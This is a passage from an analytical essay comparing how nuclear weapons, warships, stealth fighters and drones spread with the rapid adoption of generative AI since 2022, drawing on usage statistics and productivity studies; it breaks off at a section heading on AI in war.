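Most of the jumps came after 1800, which could reflect better records as much as faster progress. Grace sees no obvious rise in their frequency since then, and seven of the nine clear breaks in trend since 1900 happened by 1960.

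People who expect a sudden leap in AI sometimes cite the atomic bomb. They usually compare an AI that might begin to improve itself to a pile of uranium, in which little happens until the pile reaches a critical size and the reaction runs away. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace argues that they confuse this runaway reaction with the cause of the leap in explosive power, which was the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that gap in AI.

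### Nine states in eighty years

The table gives each nuclear state's first test and its spread lag, counted from July 1945.

| State | First test | Spread lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |
| Israel | None confirmed; probably armed by 1967 | about 22 |
| India | 1974 | 29 |
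| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 |

Tests are an imperfect marker of when a state acquired nuclear weapons. Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb by the late 1980s, years before its first test, and India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful and did not test again until 1998. The average lag is about 26 years, but it excludes the more than 180 states that have never built a bomb, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical state takes to get one. States have copied most conventional weapons far more freely.

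Five of the eight followers got the bomb in the first 22 years, and only three in the 59 years since. Many people had expected the spread to speed up. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He feared that a president in the 1970s would face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. As a candidate in 1960, he had spoken of 10, 15 or 20 countries with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003).

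Five countries had nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, and seven had them by 1975, counting Israel. Today's nine are fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970. But he gave his 1963 figures as a warning of what could happen "unless we are successful" in getting a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August. It allowed underground tests, and India's 1974 test was underground, so the ban can't explain much of the gap between Kennedy's figures and what happened.

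#### Cost and difficulty

Cost alone explains little of why nuclear weapons have spread slowly. North Korea built a bomb despite being poor, while Germany, Japan and Canada could have afforded one for decades. The Manhattan Project's accounts suggest that the main difficulty is producing the uranium or plutonium. This takes unusual equipment, and other governments can often detect the work and intervene. One of Christiano's readers argues that this is why efforts to stop the spread work at all.

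Building nuclear weapons has also become slower. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful projects begun before 1970 had taken about seven years on average, and those begun later about seventeen. All seven earlier projects had succeeded, but only three of the ten later ones had. Hymans blames bad management, especially in dictatorships whose leaders interfered with their scientists. Stricter export controls and inspections must have contributed too. With gunpowder, by contrast, late adopters needed less time than early ones to make guns decisive.

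#### The treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allowed the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them and barred all other members from acquiring any. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. So no state has tested its first bomb while it was undisputedly a member.

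This record may overstate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect, because states with no interest in the bomb had the least reason not to join. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in a 2007 statistical study that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for uninterested states being more likely to join, and still found that membership made a state less likely to seek the bomb. The treaty has probably helped, though Iraq and Libya both ran secret programmes as members.

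#### Allies and motives

States that feel safe have less reason to seek nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that from 1945 to 2000, states with lasting rivals or frequent military disputes were more likely to seek them, and states allied to a great power were less likely to. Rising income made a weapons programme more likely in poor countries, but the effect faded and then reversed as countries got richer. Most of the rich countries that have gone without nuclear weapons have American protection, which fits these findings.

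Alliances also give the protector leverage over its allies. South Korea and Taiwan had weapons programmes in the 1970s and dropped them under American pressure. Protection has recently become more attractive, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A SIPRI researcher quoted by the German broadcaster DW says nuclear policy in both countries has changed drastically since then.

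About thirty states have looked into building a bomb, and most of them stopped. Sweden did serious research before giving up in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry around 1990 and opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as the Cold War and the wars in its region were ending, and told the world in 1993. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The three states had sent all the warheads to Russia by 1996.

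These cases suggest that motive and alliances mattered more than cost. But only ten states have ever built a bomb, which is very few for a statistical study, and a study in 1963 would have had just four. Mark Bell re-examined the proposed causes in 2016 and found that few of them held up when he varied the model, and that they did poorly at predicting cases left out of the calculation.

#### Few states, very unequal arsenals

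Countries differ even more in how many nuclear warheads they have than in whether they have any. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which Russia and the United States had almost 86% and China had about 620. The world total has fallen from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but only because Russia and the United States have been dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

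### What changed in strategy, war and the economy

Japan announced its surrender six days after the Nagasaki bomb. Historians still disagree about how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's declaration of war on Japan in the same week.

For the next four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it got surprisingly little from them. It did not threaten to attack the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear programme, although the mathematician John von Neumann argued for striking first. Christiano guesses that a four-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage. Several readers disagree, because the United States had few bombs and its slow bombers might not have got past jet fighters. According to figures the American government later released, it had 13 warheads in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Another reader replies that the arsenal was small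 because the country had stopped producing at wartime speed, and that a dozen bombs on the right cities would have been enough. Nobody can test whether the lead would have been decisive.

The larger change in strategy, to mutual assured destruction, took more than a decade. Each side can now survive a first strike and devastate the attacker, which has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). Mutual assured destruction required thousands of warheads, and later missiles and submarines that an enemy could not easily destroy. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy says that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which is more willing to risk escalation.

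Conventional war went on much as it had before nuclear weapons. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although only Britain had nuclear weapons. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and is still fighting a long conventional war in Ukraine. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia has fired its new Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. They also think demand for conventional weapons is one reason Russia's nuclear modernisation is late. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

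The economic effects were small. Nuclear power stations have supplied electricity since the 1950s, but their share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and is now around 9%. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) contrasts nuclear weapons, as a relatively narrow technology, with steam, electricity and computers, whose military effects are broad and slow to arrive.

### The four measures for nuclear weapons

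| Measure | Nuclear weapons | Counted from and to |
|---|---|---|
| Transition interval | 77 years | First test to ChatGPT (2022), if AI is the next major technology |
| Gestation lag | 7–11 years | Discovery of fission (1938) or Fermi's experiments (1934) to Hiroshima |
| Spread lag | 4–61 years | First test to each later state's first test or probable first weapon |
| Transformation lag | Days to about 15 years | Hiroshima to Japan's surrender, or to mutual assured destruction |

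Nuclear weapons have the shortest gestation lag so far. Their transformation lag is also shorter than those of steam, electricity and the personal computer if only changes in strategy count. If the test is a change in ordinary war or economic output, as it was for gunpowder and steam, the transformation has not happened in eighty years. Their spread lags overlap with those of steam and electricity, and most states never acquired them.

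## Warships, aircraft and drones

Conventional weapons are a better test than nuclear weapons of whether states now copy each other faster, because no comparable treaty has limited their spread. A rival took about four times as long to match an American fighter of 2005 as to match a British battleship of 1906, which is evidence that copying has not become faster in general. Over the years it took to match the fighter, the number of countries with armed drones rose from three to more than fifty.

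### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that two things determine which states adopt a military innovation and how soon. One is financial intensity, which means the cost of each unit and whether civilian uses help to pay for the technology. The other is organisational capital, the ability of armed forces to change how they recruit, train and fight. Horowitz judges organisational capital by how narrowly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is. His adoption-capacity theory leads to different expectations for different weapons.

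| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads fast and widely | Spreads to flexible forces, including poor ones |
| Expensive | Rich states adopt it | Few adopt it, and the leaders keep their advantage for longer |

States that can't adopt a weapon, or don't want to, can find a counter to it, ally with a state that has it or move towards neutrality, Horowitz writes in the dissertation behind the book, *The diffusion of military power*.

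The aircraft carrier belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Britain put the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, into service in 1918, and the United States and Japan followed in 1922, but Britain later lost its lead in using carriers. All three navies had similar ships, but they organised flying differently. The Royal Air Force controlled the British navy's aircraft until the late 1930s, so ambitious naval officers had little reason to make a career of flying. The American and Japanese navies kept their own pilots, and from 1926 American law reserved the command of carriers for officers with aviation training. In 1941 Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor, something no other navy had tried.

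The Soviet Union had money and naval expertise, but according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in the Emirati military magazine *Al Jundi*, it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones, partly for organisational reasons. It mostly chose to counter American carriers with submarines and long-range missiles. Its first carrier able to launch conventional jet fighters entered service around 1990, some seventy years after *Argus*. China's first carrier, which entered service in 2012, began as an unfinished Soviet ship bought from Ukraine. Only about fifteen navies have ever operated carriers, and many of those started with second-hand British or American ships.

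The weak point of Horowitz's theory is measurement. Anyone can look up what a weapon costs before it spreads, but organisational capital is easiest to recognise once we know who succeeded. Horowitz also applied the theory to terrorist groups that took up suicide bombing, treating older groups as less flexible. In an exchange on the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected that a group's size is a better sign of flexibility than its age.

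### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, also argue that the best weapons are now harder to copy because weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century. This contradicts the common assumption that globalisation and espionage have made copying easier.

By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part may interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts:

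pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, so these counts are only upper limits on the number of interactions between two parts, but they explain why finding and fixing faults takes up so much of the work. Software adds to the problem. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

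A country copying a weapon therefore needs laboratories, test sites and skilled workers good enough to make use of a stolen design. Gilli and Gilli call this absorptive capacity. Before 1914 an industrial country could get most of it from its civilian factories. Even in the First World War, Rolls-Royce, a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. But no civilian industry needs stealth coatings or engines built to the tolerances of a modern fighter's.

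Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that experienced teams have it but nobody has fully written it down. For this reason, the United States has had trouble reproducing its own military technology. Remaking one material for its nuclear warheads took ten years and more than $90 million, because few records survived and most of the staff had left. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22 stealth fighter, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for all the existing aircraft.

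### The *Dreadnought* and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument on two rising powers, one of which was Germany. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany was slow to respond. Its navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, but its shipyards kept designing the older kind until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, also feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support.

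Even so, the first German equivalent, the *Nassau*, joined the fleet in October 1909, less than three years after the *Dreadnought*. It still had piston engines, and German battleships with turbines followed in 1912. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets, according to Gilli and Gilli.

The F-22 entered service in December 2005. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in late 2016 or 2017, depending on the source. China had far more help than Germany did. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22, with weaker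 engines and a body that radar could detect more easily.

Copying did not save China much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100–120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20%, but it works out to 16 to 30%.

They also use different starting points, counting Germany's three to five years from the British ship but China's twenty from the start of its own project, several years before the F-22 was in service. Counted from the rival's entry into service, Germany took 3 years and China 11 or 12, which is still a large difference. Counting from the F-117, which the United States had in service by 1983, would put China more than thirty years behind.

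#### Are the two cases comparable?

Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, replied in *The Diplomat* (2019) that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, whereas stealth depended on new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the *Dreadnought*'s design first but built more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing technologies, are a fairer comparison, and China seems to have mastered those more easily.

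In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answered that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth. That supports their view of China but doesn't answer Farley's main objection. Comparing a hard weapon that took long to copy after 2005 with an easier one that rivals copied quickly before 1914 can't show that copying in general has slowed.

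#### China since 2019

China has since moved much faster. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 report from the London defence institute RUSI, estimates that China's air force had about 50 J-20 fighters in 2020 and 300 in mid-2025, and that the factory now builds about 120 a year. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) cites the analyst Andreas Rupprecht's estimate of about 500 deliveries by mid-2026. The United States has 185 F-22s and several hundred of the newer F-35.

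The J-20 now uses Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, a change that looked nearly impossible in 2019. RUSI considers the early J-20s immature and the current version mature. American generals disagree about how much to worry about the aircraft. It has never fought an F-22, so nobody can say whether it is as good.

These numbers fit part of the Gillis' argument, since China needed about twenty years after the F-22 entered service to have a mature stealth fighter in quantity. The Gillis never claimed that China would fail, but they expected the difficulty to last, and China seems to have overcome much of it by building up its own industry. Absorptive capacity takes decades to acquire, but a country that has it can use it for later technologies. China flew at least two prototypes of the next generation of fighter in 2025, when few countries had built even one stealth fighter.

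Most countries with stealth fighters bought the F-35 from the United States instead of developing their own, as Māori leaders once bought muskets in Sydney. A weapon can therefore spread to places that could not copy it, if the maker agrees to sell.

### Armed drones

The United States first used an armed drone in combat in late 2001. The drone, a Predator, was a reusable, remotely piloted aircraft that could stay in the air for a day. Only three countries had armed drones in 2010, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists countries with large, reusable armed drones, and its earlier editions show how the number of these countries grew.

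| Date | Countries with large armed drones |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 |
| May 2022 | 26 |
| March 2025 | 48 |
| November 2026 | 54 |

Some entries are doubtful. Drone Wars UK could not confirm that four of the 26 countries listed for 2022 had working drones, and Turkish forces may operate the drones in Somalia. Molloy's figure of 118 countries today evidently includes smaller types. According to *Uncrewed military systems*, an online course, it has become almost impossible to track who has military drones.

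Twenty years after the Predator's first strike, fewer than thirty countries had armed drones, but the number then doubled in about four and a half years. This was largely because of Turkey, which has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021. The United States had been reluctant to sell them, but Turkey was willing, and its drones were cheap. Croatia paid about $95 million for six Bayraktar TB2s, including weapons, maintenance and training, which is less than the price of one J-20 fighter. Training was also quick, taking four months for Qatar's pilots.

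Building such a drone is much harder than buying one. Indonesia spent at least seven years developing its own and gave up in 2022. India ended its main project in January 2024 after more than a decade, and is waiting for American drones that should arrive in 2029. The Gillis would expect this difficulty even for an aircraft far simpler than a stealth fighter.

Owning drones is also weak evidence that a country uses them. Drone Wars UK suggests that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought their drones for prestige. Jordan was reportedly so disappointed with its Chinese drones that it put them up for sale.

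### The war in Ukraine

Smaller drones have spread even faster. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft that carries explosives. A soldier steers it while watching its camera feed through goggles. The drone usually costs a few hundred dollars and flies once. Ukraine turned to FPVs in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells.

Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, about 900 times as many. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* cites independent analysts with a lower estimate of roughly 4 million drones of all types in 2025, and 5 to 6 million in 2026. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, spoke of 8 to 9 million FPVs alone in 2026. In October 2026 the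 defence ministry said it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). This suggests that the estimate of 5 to 6 million may be too low, although the ministry is not the only buyer.

Both armies also replace their equipment quickly. The Strategist, an Australian security journal, reports that new battlefield technology in Ukraine stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. On 7 March 2024 a Ukrainian radio expert described Russian drones controlled through a thin optical cable, which made them impossible to jam. Ukrainians had copied them within a week, according to Molloy.

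This copying was quick partly because the idea was not new. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built such a drone in 2022, but that the cable was too expensive, at $1,000 for 500 metres. Production of cheap cable grew only in 2024 and 2025. Copying the design took a week, but the weapon took a year or two to spread.

Earlier wars also had fast cycles. In the summer of 1915 a new German fighter gained the upper hand over the Western Front, and by the spring of 1916 Allied aircraft had regained it. The cycles reported in Ukraine are shorter, but the changes are often smaller too, such as a new radio frequency or a different circuit board.

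### Why some weapons spread faster

| Weapon | First in service | Follower | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 | United States and Japan, 1922 | 4 years |
| Aircraft carrier for conventional jets or their predecessors | Britain, 1918 | Soviet Union, about 1990 | about 72 years |
| Stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2016–17 | 11–12 years |
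| Large armed drone | United States, 2001 | Turkey, 2016 | 15 years |
| Cable-guided FPV drone | Russia, by March 2024 | Ukraine, March 2024 | about a week |

The kind of weapon and who is trying to copy it explain the differences in lag better than the date does. The lags don't shrink steadily from 1906 to 2024. The carrier has both the longest lag and one of the shortest, and the lags for the stealth fighter and the FPV drone differ even though both weapons date from the same century. Six cases are too few to rule out a trend, but any trend is small compared with the differences between weapons.

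An FPV drone is easy to copy because its motors, cameras and radios come from the consumer market, and hobbyists have long assembled them. One soldier told Molloy that flying them had been a childhood hobby. In the first year of the war nearly all Ukrainian drones depended on Chinese parts, and by 2025 the share was about 38%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Builders had learned on imported parts and then replaced many of them. Failures also cost little. If one drone in five crashes, the army sends more, and the builder knows within days what went wrong. A stealth fighter carries a pilot, so it has to work almost every time, and each test is expensive. In this respect the drone makers are closer to the car firms that built aircraft in the First World War than to the makers of the F-22.

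Armies still have to reorganise to use cheap drones well. While fighting for its survival, Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, trained specialist operators and put drone companies into its brigades. Even then, officials took nine months to certify a mobile repair workshop that volunteers had invented in early 2023. Horowitz's theory suggests that many armies will soon own FPV drones but far fewer will use them as intensively as Ukraine does.

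Drones may also become harder to copy. In 2019 the Gillis expected the most capable ones to become as complex as crewed aircraft, and China is already testing large stealthy attack drones. They did not predict the millions of simple drones that both sides now use in Ukraine, but even those are gaining jam-resistant links and software that guides them to the target.

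## Artificial intelligence since 2022

Small drones spread quickly in Ukraine because shops already sold the parts. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, was even easier to start using. When the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most people with a web browser could open an account, and OpenAI's data centres did the computing.

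### The first 100 million users

ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users, according to the best-known estimate, from the investment bank UBS. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported it for Reuters as 100 million monthly users in January 2023. UBS put the total at 57 million at the end of December, one month after launch, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). Tang (2026), in the *Foreword* to WIPO's report, writes that ChatGPT reached 100 million in one month, but the UBS figures don't support this.

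UBS used web-traffic data, which showed about 13 million visitors a day in January. OpenAI first announced 100 million users in November 2023, but it was counting weekly users, a stricter measure. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

The weekly figures below are OpenAI's, as collected in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

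| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users (millions) |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 |
| October 2024 | 250 |
| October 2025 | 800 |
| September–October 2026 | 1,200 |

ChatGPT's weekly users more than tripled in the year to October 2025, a gain of 550 million, and then grew by half in the following year, a gain of 400 million. Slowing growth like this is typical of the upper half of an S-curve, but the total jumped from just over 1 billion to 1.2 billion in a month or two last autumn, so the slowdown may not last. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports 100 million paying customers, or about one weekly user in twelve.

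### How many people use AI

The most useful worldwide series comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes the method, which starts with anonymised data on Microsoft's own software and adjusts for device sales, internet access and population. The share was 15.1% in the first half of 2025, 16.3% in the second half and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). At one percentage point a quarter, half the world's working-age people would be using AI by about 2034.

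Microsoft's figure is probably too low. The world has about 5.3 billion people of working age, so 18.8% is about a billion, fewer than ChatGPT alone had each week a few months later. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, and that its data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft plans to add more services, which should raise China's figure especially, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* (2026). OpenAI's count may be too high, since some people have more than one account.

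Estimates for a single country can differ just as much. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026) reports that Microsoft ranked the United States 21st in the world for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33.0%. But in an August 2025 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of American adults under 65 said they used generative AI.

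Bick and colleagues compared the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies at the same age. About 20% of American adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and about 30% were online three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995. By these figures, AI spread about twice as fast as the internet and nearly three times as fast as the PC.

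The comparison is fair in that all three numbers are shares of adults, but an IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while chatbots have free versions that run on phones people already own. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI's adoption the fastest in history, but also says it depends on electricity, internet connections and computers. Nearly four billion people still lack these basics, so AI has spread quickly where these older, slower-spreading technologies were already in place.

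### "Within days" and 41 years

WIPO highlights that ChatGPT reached virtually every country within days. That figure measures a different event from the 41-year average lag that Fink and colleagues found for older and newer technologies together, though people often compare the two.

"Within days" refers to when somebody in a country first opened the website. Fink and colleagues infer their lags from how total use grew afterwards, so their estimated date can fall decades after the first use, as it did for Japan's steamships.

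In its simplest form, with income constant and no background trend, the method treats use of a technology as proportional to the number of years since adoption. As a made-up example, suppose chatbot use grows in one year by 25% in the United States and by 50% in India. Growth of 25% implies that Americans adopted chatbots four years before that year began, because use rises by a quarter between four and five years after adoption. Growth of 50% implies that Indians adopted them two years before it began. The method would therefore date adoption in India two years later than in the United States, even if people in both countries had started using ChatGPT on the same day.

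The starting points also differ. Fink and colleagues count from an invention, which may come decades before a product many people can buy, while "within days" is measured from the release of a finished product. ChatGPT is built on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and counting from then adds five years.

A fairer comparison would use first access for both the telephone and ChatGPT. By that measure, the telephone took 14 years to reach Japan, while the volume method gives 51 years for an average country. ChatGPT would still have spread much faster.

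### How much people use it

Most of ChatGPT's early growth came from new users, with less from existing ones using it more. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses households' web-browsing records to separate the two. If *a* is the share of households that use ChatGPT and *q* is the average number of sessions among those that do, then the average over all households is *aq*, and its change is

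Δ(*aq*) = *q*Δ*a* + *a*Δ*q* + Δ*a*Δ*q*.

The average number of ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. New users account for 65.5% of the rise, heavier use for 14.9%, and the combination of the two for 19.6%. These shares imply that the proportion of households using ChatGPT rose to about 2.3 times its earlier level, while sessions per household that used it grew by 30%.

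By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). It had passed a billion a day in under two years, while Google took eight years to reach a billion daily searches. With 700 million weekly users, 2.6 billion messages a day averages fewer than four per user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults were using it by then. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in a year, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* (2025). These data cover only consumer accounts, so they leave out staff who use a company subscription.

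#### At work

Bick and colleagues estimated that Americans used generative AI for 5.7% of their work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. The 5.7% figure is well above the 0.5 to 3.5% that Narayanan quoted. Workers said generative AI saved them time equal to about 1.6% of all hours worked.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on which firms are included and what counts as use. WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) reports that about 20% of businesses with ten or more employees in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI in 2025. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 52%. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) cites a much higher figure from Stanford University's AI Index, where 88% of organisations surveyed use AI. Such surveys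 tend to reach large companies and to count any use anywhere in the business. According to the same index, use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, was still below 10% in most business functions.

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that business customers who used its model, Claude, through their own software delegated whole tasks to it in about 77% of cases, compared with about half for people using the chatbot.

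The OECD data also show that adoption depends heavily on whether people want a technology. In 2025, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, but only 14% of those aged 55 to 74 did, and 43% of older people said they saw no need for it. Most people could get online in the older group, where internet use rose from 58% to 87% in the decade to 2025.

#### Between countries

Microsoft reports a widening gap in AI use between the Global North (the richer countries) and the Global South. According to its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), 24.7% of working-age people in the North and 14.1% in the South used AI in the second half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, but AI use grew at about the same percentage rate in both groups, so the South's share stayed at about 56 or 57% of the North's.

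AI use looks more equal across countries than the use of most technologies Comin and Mestieri studied. By their trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1983 about a quarter as intensively as Western countries. But Microsoft counts anyone who used AI at all during the quarter, so a student who asks a free chatbot one question a month counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Comin and Mestieri measured the volume of use and adjusted for income.

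Wealth explains some of the differences in AI adoption between countries, and language explains some of the rest. Adoption is lower than income and internet access would predict in places such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that AI handles poorly. The countries with the highest adoption include the United Arab Emirates, where 73.3% of working-age people use AI, and Singapore, where 64.3% do. Adoption in South Korea rose 3.5 percentage points in one quarter, to 40.6%.

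### Output and jobs

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This growth rate was towards the bottom of its range over the previous two years, but above the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and close to the average since the 1940s.

A large effect from AI would be hard to miss in this number, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed. If firms had turned the full 1.6% of hours saved into extra output, and the saving had built up evenly over the three years after ChatGPT's release, AI would have raised annual productivity growth by about half a percentage point. Growth often varies by more than that for other reasons.

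Studies of particular jobs give clearer results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-service agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners improved the most, while the most skilled agents hardly improved.

Results for programmers are less clear. In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, randomly chose which tasks experienced developers could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to do some tasks without AI, which biased the results. METR concluded that the tools probably saved time by early 2026, but that it could no longer measure how much.

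AI seems to affect individual tasks more than it affects pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours larger than a percent or two. The data end in 2024, so they provide little evidence about AI agents.

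There are signs that AI is reducing employment among young workers. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by almost 20%, according to the Stanford index as reported by Exame, though there have been no large-scale losses in employment overall. Brynjolfsson and other colleagues had found the same drop in payroll records in 2025. Interest rates could also explain it, since employers had begun to advertise fewer programming jobs before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson's group therefore compared occupations within the same firm and found that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI still did worse than those in other jobs. AI is therefore a likely cause, though probably not the only one.

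In late 2025, Anthropic also estimated that wide use of the models of the time could raise American productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. A few months later, it lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks that Claude fails. Either gain would be very large by the standards of the last fifty years. Both estimates assume that businesses everywhere adopt AI within ten years, which is the point in dispute.

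### Copying between developers

AI companies copy each other's abilities much faster than navies or air forces copied ships and aircraft. Germany, for example, took three years to match the *Dreadnought*. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in early 2026 that since 2023 Chinese models had taken seven months on average to match American ones, with a range of four to fourteen months.

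DeepSeek's model was also open-weight: the company published the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computers could run it. Using a different method, Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average in 2025, and the best were still some months behind in late 2026. Users in poor countries can benefit most, since an open model costs little. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that DeepSeek has been becoming more popular in Africa.

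Rivals can copy AI advances faster because researchers publish many of their methods and move between companies, and because a developer can train a model on another model's answers. The lag also depends on when companies release their models. The leaders test theirs in private first, so a rival that matches the best public model may still be behind the best one in existence.

### Use in war

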